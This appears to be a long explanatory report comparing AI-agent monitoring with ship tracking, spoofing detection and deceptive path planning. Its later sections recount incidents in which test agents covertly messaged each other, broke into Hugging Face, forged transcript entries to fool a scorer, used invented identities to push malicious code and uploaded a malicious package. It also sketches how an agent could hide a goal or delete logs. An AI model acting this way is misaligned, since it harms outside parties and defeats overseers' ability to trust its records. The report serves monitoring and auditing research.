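Catching models from their actions alone may also be getting harder. 凤凰网 reports that newer models evaded an action-only monitor more often than earlier ones in AISI's simulated tests.

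Adding a second action-only monitor would improve detection only if it caught cases the first one missed. Storf and colleagues found that several leading models performed about equally well as monitors, but similar scores don't show whether the models missed the same cases. Taylor personally recommends more research into which monitoring methods are likely to fail together.

### The choice between misses and false alarms

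*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared many more monitors on a wider range of misbehaviour. It tested 22 language models as monitors on 1,505 pairs of responses, each containing a bad and a good response to the same request. A monitor therefore had to judge what the model had done, and couldn't do well by learning which requests sounded suspicious.

| Kind of misbehaviour | Responses, good and bad | Example |
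|---|---|---|
| Safety and permission violations | 1,172 | Writing insecure code |
| Sycophancy and bias | 962 | Changing a correct answer to match a misleading cue |
| Specification gaming | 876 | Exploiting a loophole in how somebody will judge the work |

To separate misbehaviour from ordinary mistakes, the researchers counted a wrong answer as sycophancy only if the same model had answered correctly without the cue. They counted a case as specification gaming only if two experts agreed that the model had tried to look successful while violating the real purpose of the task.

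Across most of the monitors, lower miss rates came with higher false-alarm rates. The openly available models had consistently higher miss rates than the commercial ones. This matters to an auditor who has to run a monitor on local computers because confidential logs cannot be sent to another company. But the study mostly used models that cost less than $10 per million output tokens, so more expensive monitors might have done better.

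Yang and colleagues also retrained a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on 153,581 examples. It improved mainly at detecting misbehaviour similar to its training examples, and did not reliably improve on new kinds. The intrusion detectors that Axelsson reviewed had the same weakness.

The benchmark provides less direct evidence about hidden goals than the test by Storf and colleagues. It covers question answering and reasoning as well as code, and some responses include the model's chain of thought. A model can also flatter a user or write insecure code without having any lasting goal.

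### Whether test results predict real performance

All of these error rates depend on the test cases researchers chose. *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that one monitor that read reasoning as well as actions missed between 0.2 and 23 per cent of harmful actions in an AISI study, depending on how the researchers had prepared the test cases.

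A low miss rate may mean that the monitor is good or that the test cases were easy. An auditor can at least ask who made the cases, whether they also built the monitor, and how hard they tried to make the cases difficult.

AI companies face the same problem when they monitor their own agents. In *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, examined how OpenAI and Anthropic test the monitors that review their agents' work afterwards. Both companies use transcripts constructed to contain harmful actions and check whether the monitor flags them.

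GovAI concludes that outsiders cannot judge how well this monitoring works overall from what the companies publish. Anthropic, for example, reports how often its monitors flag the constructed transcripts, but not how often flagged transcripts reach a human reviewer, and later filters can discard them. If a monitor flagged 95 per cent of harmful runs and the filters kept 60 per cent of the flagged runs, a reviewer would see only 57 per cent of the harmful runs.

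## How the observed party can mislead the observer

Most of the tests described so far gave the observer a complete and accurate record of what the target did. A target with something to hide can leave no record, leave a false one, or leave a true record of behaviour chosen to mislead. People who track ships have dealt with missing and false records for years. Misleading behaviour is harder to measure in the field, but researchers who study route planning have worked out how much less efficient it makes a route and how long the deception can last.

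### Ships that stop broadcasting

A crew can switch off its AIS transmitter, which leaves a gap in the ship's track. Gaps can also have innocent causes, such as too many ships transmitting in the same place or poor equipment on the ship or at the receiver (Ford, Peel and colleagues, 2018, *Detecting suspicious activities at sea based on anomalies in Automatic Identification Systems*).

Welch, Clavelle and colleagues (2022), in *Hot spots of unseen fishing vessels*, looked for deliberate switch-offs in 3.7 billion AIS messages that fishing vessels sent between 2017 and 2019. They counted a gap only if it met four conditions:

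- The ship was more than 50 nautical miles from shore, away from crowded radio channels and the handover between shore stations and satellites.
- Satellites normally received more than 10 positions a day from each ship in that area.
- The gap lasted at least 12 hours, because the number of satellites overhead varies too much over shorter periods.
- Satellites had received at least 14 positions from the ship in the 12 hours before the gap.

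This left 55,368 suspected switch-offs, which hid up to 6 per cent of the fishing fleet's activity in those waters. More than 40 per cent of the vessels there had at least one.

On gaps whose cause was already known, the method had a false-alarm rate of 3.7 per cent and a precision of 86 per cent. The published scores also imply that about a third of the gaps in the test were deliberate, and that the method missed roughly half of those. If only one gap in ten were deliberate, the precision would fall to a little under 60 per cent. In some seas, the share of deliberate gaps may be closer to one in ten. *Unseen overlap between fishing vessels and top predators in the northeast Pacific* attributes only 11 to 16 per cent of the region's unseen fishing activity to deliberate switch-offs, and most of it to technical problems such as low satellite coverage.

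Near-perfect results in this field need careful checking. In *Machine Learning-Assisted Anomaly Detection in Maritime Navigation Using AIS Data*, Singh and Heymann (2020) trained a neural network that distinguished deliberate AIS switch-offs from lost signals with 99.9 per cent accuracy. But only 150 of its 123,302 examples of lost signals were real. The researchers made the rest by changing ships' recorded positions to more than 40 nautical miles from the receiver, and they treated long silences within that range as deliberate. The network had mostly learned to measure distance. It had no examples of crews known to have switched off their transmitters.

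Even a confirmed AIS switch-off is weak evidence of wrongdoing. Welch and colleagues found that tuna boats switched off AIS more often near areas with pirate attacks, and trawlers did so more often over rich fishing grounds, perhaps to hide the grounds from competitors. Trawlers off Alaska disappeared from AIS while US authorities could still follow them on a separate system. By contrast, the *Oyang 77* switched off AIS nine times beside Argentina's waters before the coastguard caught it and authorities charged it with fishing there illegally.

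In another case, a fishing vessel switched off its main transmitter but left a second one running on its fishing gear. The second signal showed the vessel meeting a refrigerated cargo ship to hand over its catch. Both ships had permission for the transfer, though some fleets use such transfers to launder illegal fish.

### Counting the ships that AIS misses

If a ship isn't broadcasting, an observer can still detect it with a sensor that doesn't depend on the ship's cooperation, such as satellite radar, which can detect ships at night and through cloud.

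*Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea* (Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues, 2024) compared radar images of coastal waters from 2017 to 2021 with 53 billion AIS positions. It found no matching broadcast for 72 to 76 per cent of industrial fishing vessels, or for 21 to 30 per cent of transport and energy vessels. For the open ocean, *Revealing the global longline fleet with satellite radar* (Kroodsma, Hochberg and colleagues, 2022) estimated that ships without AIS accounted for about 35 per cent of longline fishing north of Madagascar, but only 10 per cent near French Polynesia and Kiribati's Line Islands.

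A ship that appears on radar but not in AIS data may not have switched off its transponder. The rules on which ships must carry AIS vary by country, vessel size and type of work. Satellites receive AIS signals poorly in some busy waters, and some governments restrict data from shore stations. Paolo and colleagues therefore call these ships "not publicly tracked", a term that does not imply a motive.

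AIS data alone suggests that Europe and Asia have similar amounts of fishing, but 70 per cent of the fishing vessels in the radar images were in Asia. Even if every AIS message were true, an observer could reach the wrong conclusion because some vessels are missing from the data.

Radar has gaps too. It detected more than 90 per cent of vessels at least 50 metres long, but only a little over 70 per cent of 25-metre vessels. The two satellites together passed over coastal waters about once every six days, so ships had plenty of time to meet unseen between passes.

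### Sanctioned tankers and silent drones

Sanctions give tanker owners a strong reason to hide where they load and unload. FleetLeaks' *Russia's Shadow Fleet Expands Under Own Flag* (2026) reports that sanctioned tankers carried 67 per cent of Russia's seaborne crude oil in September 2026.

It is much less clear how many sanctioned ships switch off AIS. On 21 September 2026, the tracking site Dark Fleet Watch (2026) had received AIS messages from only 90 of 2,115 sanctioned vessels in the previous week. The other 2,025 (96 per cent) may have switched off AIS or been out of range of the site's receivers, so these figures don't show how many switched it off.

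The site also listed eight recent gaps, the longest just under 11 hours. Welch and colleagues ignored gaps shorter than 12 hours. That rule is strict enough to exclude reception problems, but it would also have excluded all eight of these gaps. In one, a ship covered 27 nautical miles in 10 hours 40 minutes. That distance takes less than three hours at 10 knots, so the ship may have waited, drifted or met another ship.

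Some drones transmit nothing from the start, because a drone that follows a stored route may not need a radio link to a pilot. Radio detectors can't pick up these drones, so counter-drone teams depend on radar and cameras.

A gap in an AI agent's log can be accidental or deliberate. If the entries stop at 14:10 and resume at 14:40, the logging service may have crashed, the network may have lost the records, or the agent may have stopped the service. The gap is more suspicious if the service seldom fails, if it was working normally just before, and if other agents on the same machine kept producing entries. Numbering the entries makes a deleted one noticeable. A signal logged every minute, even when the agent is idle, lets an auditor tell inactivity from a break in logging.

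### Ships in places they never visited

AIS messages from ships carry no proof of who sent them or that their contents are true. *Data integrity vs. inference accuracy in large AIS datasets* (Kiersztyn, Czerwinski and colleagues, 2025) stresses that navigators need to check the messages against radar and what they can see. ADS-B messages from aircraft have the same weakness.

A crew sometimes falsifies its own ship's reported position. Admiralty (2025), the British publisher of nautical charts, shows ships whose reported tracks circle an offshore platform or put them at an airport. It warns that some vessels report false positions to hide their location when operating near sanctioned locations.

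In other cases a ship misleads observers unintentionally, because someone else has interfered with its satellite navigation. In spoofing, someone transmits false navigation signals, so the ship's receiver calculates the wrong position and its AIS broadcasts it. Jamming is cruder. It drowns the satellite signals in noise so that the receiver can't calculate a position at all. *GNSS Interference in Maritime* (2026), published by RNTF, a foundation that campaigns for more reliable navigation, summarises a report by the Royal Institute of Navigation. It estimates that interference affects hundreds of vessels a day, and mentions at least two collisions and groundings in 2025 that news reports linked to interference.

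Other counts suggest a similar scale, but they are hard to compare. Windward, a ship-tracking data company, counted about 6,700 affected vessels worldwide in the last quarter of 2025, and more than 1,100 in the Gulf in the first two weeks of the Iran conflict, which began on 28 February 2026. Marina Civil's *GNSS disruption causing navigational challenges in the Strait of Hormuz* gives the same Gulf figure for a 24-hour period.

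In the broadest study, Georgia Institute of Technology researchers examined AIS ship-tracking data from more than 367,000 vessels. They found 31 areas where positions were persistently abnormal, and strong evidence of large-area GPS spoofing in at least 22 of them, according to RNTF's *367,000-Ship Study, 22 GPS Spoofing Hot Spots* (2026).

Aircraft have the same problem. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, warned in a July 2026 revision of its safety bulletin that interference was becoming more severe and more sophisticated. RNTF's *Likely Russian Naval Jamming Hits Netherlands* (2026) describes GPS interference, probably from a Russian ship, that affected Dutch aviation on 9 November 2026.

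A ship may report a false position because someone else has interfered with its satellite navigation signals. UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Hundreds of Ships in Middle East Struggle Against GNSS Interference* suggests that Gulf states may be disrupting these signals along their own coasts to divert attacking drones. An AI agent can be misled similarly. If an attacker has altered a supplier's web page, a purchasing agent may record a false price in good faith, and an auditor who finds the error should not assume that the agent invented it.

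### Finding false positions in the broadcasts themselves

Winkel, Willems and colleagues (2026), in *SeaSpoofFinder*, tried to detect spoofing from AIS alone. Their software works in three steps.

1. Find ships whose position jumps so far that they would have had to travel at an impossible speed.
2. Discard jumps with likely technical causes, such as a fault in one coordinate or an identity number that several ships share.
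3. Keep a jump only if at least two ships leave from the same area, typically within 10 kilometres of each other, and arrive at almost the same point, typically within 10 metres.

The third step works because receivers that lock onto the same false signal calculate almost the same false position. Between December 2025 and February 2026, the software repeatedly detected such jumps near Kaliningrad, St Petersburg, Murmansk and Haifa, and in the Black Sea.

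It also found many jumps around Amsterdam that recurred daily, with some ships apparently moving as far as Africa. Winkel and colleagues suspect faults in the data, though these jumps had passed every test. Unintentional errors of this sort are common. Kiersztyn and colleagues found tankers recorded as moored but with a speed of 102 knots. That is close to the highest number the AIS speed field can hold, so it is probably a missing or corrupted reading.

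The two-ship rule reduces such errors, but it also excludes any ship that falsifies its position alone, which is the case that matters most to someone looking for concealment.

False ship tracks may also become more convincing. Near Kaliningrad, several ships appeared to sail round the same smooth circles. The circles off Haifa were uneven and usually belonged to one ship each, so they were probably real manoeuvres. Winkel and colleagues raise the possibility that whoever produces the false tracks designs some to resemble normal sailing. A detector that looks for impossible movements will miss a false track that contains none.

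### Checking against a record the target does not control

For both ships and agents, a more reliable check is to compare the target's report with a record from a source the target cannot change.

| Target's own record | Independent record | Ship | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports an event | Agrees | Radar shows a ship at the reported position | The mail server holds the three emails that the agent logged |
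| Reports nothing | Shows an event | Radar shows a ship that isn't on AIS | The mail server holds a fourth email |
| Reports an event | Shows nothing | Radar finds no ship at the reported position | The agent logged a test run, but the machine never started the test program |

A mismatch still needs an explanation. Radar may have missed a small ship, and the fourth email may be an automatic reply.

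The two records also have to be actually independent. In October 2025, JMIC (2025), a naval information centre for merchant shipping, reported interference in and around the Red Sea and the Gulf that affected ships' electronic charts, radar plotting, AIS and distress radio together, because all of them took positions from navigation satellites. A chart's agreement with AIS does not confirm a ship's position if both use the same false signal. Shipping Telegraph's *Mapping GNSS interference on shipping from the Black Sea to the Gulf* reports a survey in which 36 per cent of respondents had little confidence that their systems could detect AIS spoofing.

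For an AI agent, the independent record is a log that the infrastructure writes. The operating system can record which programs start and which files change, a network gateway can record outside connections, and a bank records payments. An agent's own summary of its work is not independent, even if the operator stores it in the same file. Two logs that both copy the agent's description of an action count as one record.

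Whether a log is independent of the agent depends on the agent's permissions. In the export-button example, the agent deleted access.log and reported that it had "tidied up". If the machine had sent each entry, as it was written, to a separate store that the agent had no permission to change, the auditor would have the deleted entries and a record of the deletion.

The store can also add to each entry a short code calculated from all the entries before it. Changing an old entry would change every later code, so an auditor who had kept a copy of a recent code could detect the alteration. The auditor still couldn't tell from the codes whether an entry was true when the system wrote it.

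Even if the agent can't alter a log, the operator may control it and may want to hide some events. A third-party auditor can compare the operator's logs with those of counterparties, such as the company that received an email or the bank that made a payment. Infrastructure logs also leave the "semantic gap" open. For example, a gateway may record that 40 megabytes went to a file-sharing service but not what they contained.

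### A true record of a misleading route

A target that knows an observer has a complete and accurate track of its movements can still choose a route that makes another destination look more likely. *Deceptive Path-Planning* (Masters and Sardina, 2017) analyzes how much a target can deceive an observer who uses Ramírez and Geffner's goal-recognition method.

The last deceptive point is the last place on a route where the true goal does not yet look most likely to the observer. After that point, the observer ranks the true goal first for the rest of the route.

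A van starts on open ground, 10 kilometres from both an east and a west warehouse, which are 12 kilometres apart. It is secretly going to the east one. For each warehouse, the observer compares the van's remaining distance with its distance at the start. The distance already driven is the same for both, so only the van's current position affects the comparison. Because the van started equally far from both warehouses, the nearer one is the more likely destination.

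Masters and Sardina give a formula for the radius around the true goal within which deception has to stop:

```
radius = (goal to decoy + start to goal − start to decoy) / 2
       = (12 + 10 − 10) / 2
       = 6 km
```

If there is more than one possible decoy, the smallest result applies. In this example, whenever the van is within 6 kilometres of the east warehouse, it is closer to that warehouse than to the west one.

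| Route to the east warehouse | Total distance | Distance left when the east warehouse becomes likeliest |
|---|---|---|
| Straight there | 10 km | 10 km |
| To the midpoint between the warehouses, then east | 14 km | 6 km |
| To the west warehouse first, then east | 22 km | 6 km |

Driving to the midpoint keeps the van equally far from both warehouses for 8 kilometres. Driving to the west warehouse first suggests the wrong destination but requires a much longer route. It may also stop misleading a person sooner than it stops misleading the formula. A person would see the van pass the west warehouse without stopping and infer that it was going to the other one. The formula uses only the van's current position, so it would keep rating the west warehouse as more likely until the van reached the midpoint.

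Masters and Sardina tested deceptive path-planning on 50 routes across computer-game maps, each with three candidate goals besides the real one. Visiting a decoy first made the journey 74 per cent longer on average. The increase was only 15 per cent for the shortest route that stayed deceptive until the agent was so close to the real goal that an observer would judge it the most likely.

Honest travellers also misled the observer. Halfway to the radius, 40 per cent of the shortest routes still did not make the true goal look the most likely, because the best route to one place is often the best route to several. An ambiguous route is therefore weak evidence of an intent to deceive.

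The observer in these tests did not expect deception. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) showed simulated routes to 69 people who had reason to expect it. The participants identified a deceptive agent's goal less reliably than an honest agent's, but the true goal still became clearer as they saw more of the route. The method that hid the goal better also earned the agent less reward.

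An observer who suspects deception can give the route less weight. Masters and Sardina cite an argument by Hespanha (2006) that an observer who doesn't know what to believe should decide as if they had made no observations. The deception has then made the route useless as evidence, but it can no longer make the observer confident in a wrong answer.

### Observers that learn or intervene

Deception is harder to sustain against an observer who sees the same target repeatedly. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, simulated 400 encounters on maps with five possible goals. In each encounter, a neural network estimated the probability of each goal from the first 40 to 60 per cent of the agent's route, and was then updated using the full route and the true goal.

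An agent with a fixed style of deception did well at first because the observer had trained only on honest routes. Its advantage shrank as the observer learned the pattern. A second agent changed its behaviour after every encounter in response to the observer's latest estimate. It also became less effective, because it was always adapting to an outdated version of the observer.

Cao and colleagues then built an agent that also accounted for the observer's learning. After every two encounters, it adjusted the starting point for its next changes so that they would work better against the updated observer. It remained the most deceptive agent throughout, and its routes were more varied and slightly longer.

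The researchers also simulated pirates who chased the agent by heading for the goal that the observer rated most likely, so a wrong prediction sent them to the wrong place. As the observer gained experience, the pirates caught every type of agent more often, and even the best deception therefore became less effective. The capture rate rose most slowly for the agent that anticipated the observer's learning.

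Another way to intervene is to alter the environment so that routes to different goals separate earlier, which Masters and Sardina describe in work by Keren and colleagues (2014). Closing a shared road, for example, could force the van to choose a direction sooner. Masters and Sardina warn that this can also help a deceiver, who can then head unmistakably for a decoy sooner.

### Which limits apply to software agents

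*Domain-Independent Deceptive Planning*, by Price, Pereira and colleagues, extends deceptive planning from maps to planning problems in general. Deceptive planning therefore does not depend on physical movement, although several of the limits on deception do.

The van has to drive farther to deceive its observer. A software agent can read ten irrelevant files in seconds at almost no cost, and unlike a tanker, it has no fuel bill or delivery date that would make the detour conspicuous. Time and spending limits constrain detours somewhat, but a few extra tool calls would fit within most of them. Those calls appear in the log, where an auditor may notice that they served no purpose.

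An agent can complete its assigned task and also pursue a hidden goal. If it was asked to repair a login page, for example, a log that ends with the page repaired doesn't rule out that the agent also stole a password.

The radius can shrink to zero when the hidden goal lies on the way to the official one. Suppose the van's true destination is a house 6 kilometres along the straight 10-kilometre road to a warehouse. The radius is then (4 + 6 − 10) / 2 = 0. The van takes the shortest route to both, so an observer can't tell its real destination until it stops. An agent that plants a weakness in session.py while repairing it can hide its goal even better, because it can achieve that goal without stopping the official task.

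Sending the password to an outside server reveals a hidden goal, but by then the theft is complete, whereas the van's observer has 6 kilometres in which to react. Operators can gain some time to react by holding certain actions, such as connections to new addresses, until somebody approves them.

Observers can also change the environment so that the two goals lead to different actions sooner. If the tests use a separate password that opens only a test database, an agent making an honest repair no longer has any reason to touch credentials.env, so copying the file distinguishes the two goals at an early step. This works only for hidden goals that someone has thought of, and it would not help with the weakness in session.py.

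Learning from repeated encounters may help an auditor less than it helped the observer in the simulation, because that observer found out the true goal after every run. An auditor finds it out only when the deception fails, and may record successful deceptions as honest work. A detector that learned from those records would become more likely to accept the same behaviour next time.

Unlike that observer, which had to show the agent its estimates after each encounter, an auditor can keep suspicion scores private. This advantage disappears if a developer uses those scores to train the agent, because training would give the agent the feedback it needs to adapt to the monitor.

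## From an alarm to a finding about intent

An observer can misjudge intent even when nobody has tampered with the record. After an alarm, someone has to decide whether the act was deliberate, careless or accidental, and the same track may fit all three. Maritime and aviation cases show how people have decided this with good tracking data, and why the data was seldom enough.

### A climbing airliner that the crew reported as descending

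On 3 July 1988, the US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The Airbus had taken off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used, and was flying towards the ship on its way to Dubai. The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and its crew mistook the airliner for an attacking F-14 fighter.

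The ship's combat system, Aegis, recorded the whole flight. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the US Navy's investigation, which compared the recordings with the crew's reports. According to the recordings, the aircraft climbed steadily from take-off until the missiles hit it, stayed in a commercial air corridor and transmitted a civilian identity code. Crew members had reported a military code and, in the final minutes, an aircraft descending towards the ship.

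The error began soon after take-off, when an operator reported briefly receiving a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. The recordings contain no such code from the airliner. According to Fogarty, the operator's equipment was still set to the airport's range and had probably picked up a military aircraft there.

Once the crew thought the aircraft was an F-14, they fitted later evidence to that idea. One officer reported falling altitudes while the system recorded rising ones. The investigation concluded that stress may have led crew members to distort the data unconsciously, to "make available evidence fit a preconceived scenario". The captain depended on these reports because the large screens in front of him did not display altitude.

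*Criticality of data quality as exemplified in two disasters* (Fisher and Kingma, 2001) discusses another possible cause. The system had given the airliner a new track number and reassigned its old one to a distant American aircraft that was descending. Anyone who looked up the old number would have seen falling altitudes. The officer may therefore have read the display correctly but looked at the wrong aircraft.

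The crew also treated silence as a sign of hostility. They sent several radio warnings and got no reply, but most went out on a military frequency that the airliner could not receive. The others described the aircraft in terms its pilots might not have recognised as referring to them.

The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, was following the same aircraft and decided it was not a threat, partly because it was not using the kind of radar an attacking fighter would need. His ship was not in a gun battle, which may have made it easier for him to consider other explanations.

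Like the crew of the Vincennes, an auditor who opens an AI agent's log because of an alarm about theft tends to see what they expect to find. Copying a file looks like preparation, and a missing reply looks like evasion. One precaution is to give the log to a second reviewer who doesn't know what the alarm was about and see whether they reach the same conclusion.

### Two dragged anchors in the Baltic

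The Vincennes crew had a few minutes to decide. Investigators of damaged cables in the Baltic Sea had weeks or months, and they still found intent difficult to establish.

On 25 December 2024, the Estlink 2 power cable between Finland and Estonia failed as the oil tanker Eagle S passed over it. Four data cables in the area also broke. On 26 January 2025, a data cable between Latvia and the Swedish island of Gotland broke as the cargo ship Vezhen sailed across it. In both cases, AIS data showed that the ship was over the cable when it failed, which gave the authorities good reason to stop the ship.

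AIS messages do not include the position of a ship's anchor. A dragging anchor slows a ship, but engine trouble and heavy seas do too, so even a clear loss of speed is only indirect evidence of dragging. Investigators had to examine the ships and the seabed to establish how the cables broke, and they also needed evidence about the condition of the equipment and what the crews knew to establish why.

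Swedish prosecutors ruled out sabotage by the Vezhen on 3 February 2025, about a week after the cable broke. They confirmed that the ship had caused the damage, but blamed bad weather, faulty equipment and poor seamanship.

In Finland, investigators followed a drag mark along the seabed and recovered an anchor. Prosecutors said the Eagle S had dragged it for about 90 kilometres. In August 2025, they charged the captain and two officers with aggravated criminal damage and aggravated interference with communications. The officers denied the charges. The dispute was partly about why they had kept sailing after the ship lost speed. They might have known the anchor was down, failed to check, or believed something else had slowed the ship.

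The Helsinki District Court dismissed the case on 3 October 2025. It found that the prosecution had not proved intent. It also treated the damage, which happened outside Finland's territorial waters, as an "incident of navigation" under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea. The convention allows only the country where the ship is registered (the Cook Islands) or the officers' home countries to prosecute such an incident. The prosecution appealed.

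| | Vezhen | Eagle S |
|---|---|---|
| AIS track | Crossed the cable as it broke | Crossed the cables as they broke |
| Physical cause | Dragged anchor | Dragged anchor |
| Finding about intent | Prosecutors ruled out sabotage | The court found intent unproven |
| Finding about carelessness | Poor seamanship contributed | Left to other countries' courts |

The Swedish prosecutors could explain how the accident happened, whereas the Finnish court decided only that there wasn't enough evidence of a deliberate act. Its ruling doesn't establish that the officers were innocent or careful.

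An auditor of AI agents should make the same distinction. "We found no evidence that the agent meant to leak the records" is a much weaker conclusion than "the agent leaked them because its instructions named the wrong folder". If a report only clears the agent, readers have to guess which of these the auditor means.

### What the agents that attacked Hugging Face wanted

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining what the agents did and why. Their findings appear in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

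The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into a program through a particular weakness and retrieve a secret string called a flag. The designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs cannot be broken into that way. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but the agents found a way to leave each other messages in the names of folders in a shared software store. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in this way, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

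The investigators had the messages and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. Records of actions and messages were enough to establish the order of events, including which agent found working Hugging Face passwords and which first ran its own code on the company's servers. The messages also showed who was giving orders. To check how complete the transcripts were, METR picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that produced each one. It found the exact action for 93 and a probable author for six more.

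The motive was less obvious, but METR concluded, largely from the agents' reasoning text, that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The Decoder had reported, from OpenAI's early account, that they broke in to steal solutions to a cybersecurity test. In METR's analysis, an AI model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour and listed every reason they gave. It found an interest in the scorer in 97 of them and in solutions or other agents' transcripts in 89. It classified the scorer as the main motive for about 60 and solutions or transcripts for about 30.

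An agent could download a private dataset for either purpose, so a list of stolen files could not have shown which one the agents had. Their messages, which also count as external telemetry, might have revealed it, since many openly discussed the scorer. But the investigators always had the agents' reasoning as well, so their work doesn't show how much an outsider could have learned from the messages alone.

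The agents went ahead with the attack because they were mistaken about how the test was scored. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task and could have submitted it. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check their transcripts and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. An auditor who knew how the scorer worked would have seen the agents attack another company for days when they already had the answer, and might reasonably have suspected a much larger goal.

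The reasoning was also the best evidence that the agents knew they were exceeding their task. One wrote that the attack was "outside intended scope" but continued because the task was impossible and its peers were doing it. A few showed some restraint. An agent with access to a stolen email account asked the others whether it could write to the owner of a private dataset, but dropped the idea when another agent objected. An auditor could have followed this exchange from the messages alone.

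### Who the agents were hiding from

At least 20 per cent of the agents for which METR had transcripts showed a clear interest in tampering with those transcripts. In every case the investigators saw, the agents' stated purpose was to fool the automatic scorer, although in an action log the tampering would look like an attempt to hide the attack from people. The agents often reasoned about avoiding automatic security checks, but only rarely and weakly about avoiding detection by humans.

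Some of the tampering worked. One agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the transcript gave the output as "SPOOFTEST". A background program the agent had set up earlier had replaced the real command with another. METR found clear evidence of false entries in 96 transcripts, or about 7 per cent. The false entries were all small, obvious tests, and the transcripts showed the steps that set them up. METR could not rule out more skilful forgeries, because they would have been harder to find.

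Other deception was visible without any reasoning text. An agent proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and labelled it as temporary network diagnostics. An auditor can detect the lie by comparing the label with the code. Storf and colleagues' monitors used similar mismatches between what an agent said and what it did.

Interviews with nine OpenAI researchers added context missing from the transcripts. One researcher pointed out that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain why so many followed orders from strangers. Testing this explanation would have required experiments with the model. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, a prototype that OpenAI never intended to release carried out most of the attack. OpenAI had shut the prototype down and encrypted it, so the investigators could not question it or run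 it again.

The investigators also relied heavily on another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read the transcripts, many of which were millions of tokens long. Sol accounted for about 5 per cent of the agents involved in the attack. METR found that it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and its account of the disguised code change did not make clear that the change was malicious. The investigators found no sign that Sol was lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed. The conclusion that agents seldom tried to deceive humans is therefore less certain than the sequence of events.

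### Whether an agent knew its targets were real

On 28 July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 attempts at a hacking exercise by several models with internet access. In 10 of these attempts, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions.

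In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, then used invented identities to press one of them to approve the code. When somebody challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code.

These actions are strong evidence of deception, and GitHub, the website that hosted the project, had its own record of many of them. But the actions don't show whether the agent knew that the maintainer was a real person. In a hacking exercise, an agent might assume that everyone it meets is a character in the game. AISI had the agent's reasoning text as well as its actions, and still could not say when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world.

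Comparing the runs showed that a mistake in the instructions cannot fully explain the agents' behavior. In some runs, the mistake led the agent to believe that it could not solve the exercise without breaking the rules, but agents also behaved this way in runs where they had everything they needed.

Anthropic (2026) investigated four similar incidents in which its own models attacked real systems during exercises that were supposed to have no internet access. In July, the company had said that the models seemed to believe their targets were simulated, because they repeatedly described the targets that way in their reasoning. It later withdrew this conclusion and wrote that it should not have relied only on the models' stated beliefs.

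The change came mainly from a closer study of one Mythos 5 run. The model had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, and 15 outside machines installed it. Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each result the model had received, without the surrounding context. The copies judged 79 per cent of these results to come from real systems. In the original run, the model's reasoning clearly treated incoming evidence as a sign of the real internet only three times, for about 1 per cent of its actions. Like the crew of the Vincennes, the model had accurate data but interpreted it to fit what it had already concluded.

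The company then reran the model from a point just before it committed to the upload and changed the evidence it saw. When the company added signs that the internet was real, the share of reruns in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent. The model acted outside its sandbox in about 45 per cent of reruns with or without those signs, so the belief it expressed apparently had little influence on what it did.

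When Anthropic inserted a line stating that the server was live on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22 per cent of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do so. Anthropic calls the behaviour reckless, which seems more accurate than calling it an honest mistake or a deliberate attack on strangers, because the model continued while it was unsure whether the server was live and mostly stopped once it had no doubt.

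Reruns changed the picture of two other models as well:

- An unreleased research model broke into other companies' systems, then realised that they were real and stopped. From its log, it looks like an agent that made a mistake and corrected it. In most reruns it continued the attack, so the good ending may have been luck.
- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. This supports the view that it had misunderstood its permission.

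These reruns have weaknesses. They begin partway through, after the model has already done questionable things, and another model often has to invent the replies that real computers would have sent. Anthropic was also investigating its own products, though it has agreed to let METR investigate the same incidents independently.

### The intention quotient

Anthropic's researchers compared what a model did with what it would have done in slightly different circumstances. In *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba (2025) bases a formal measure of intent on a similar comparison.

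The method describes the agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process. This is a list of possible situations, the actions available in each, and the probability that each action leads to each new situation. The analyst picks an outcome, such as a collision or a data leak, and calculates three probabilities of reaching it from the agent's current situation:

- the highest probability that any policy (a rule for choosing actions) could achieve
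- the lowest probability that any policy could achieve
- the probability under the agent's own policy.

Two numbers follow from these:

```
agency = highest − lowest

intention quotient = (agent's own − lowest) / (highest − lowest)
```

Agency measures how much the agent's choices could affect the outcome. The quotient is 1 if the agent does all it can to bring about the outcome and 0 if it does all it can to avoid it. A high quotient counts as evidence of intent only if agency is also high.

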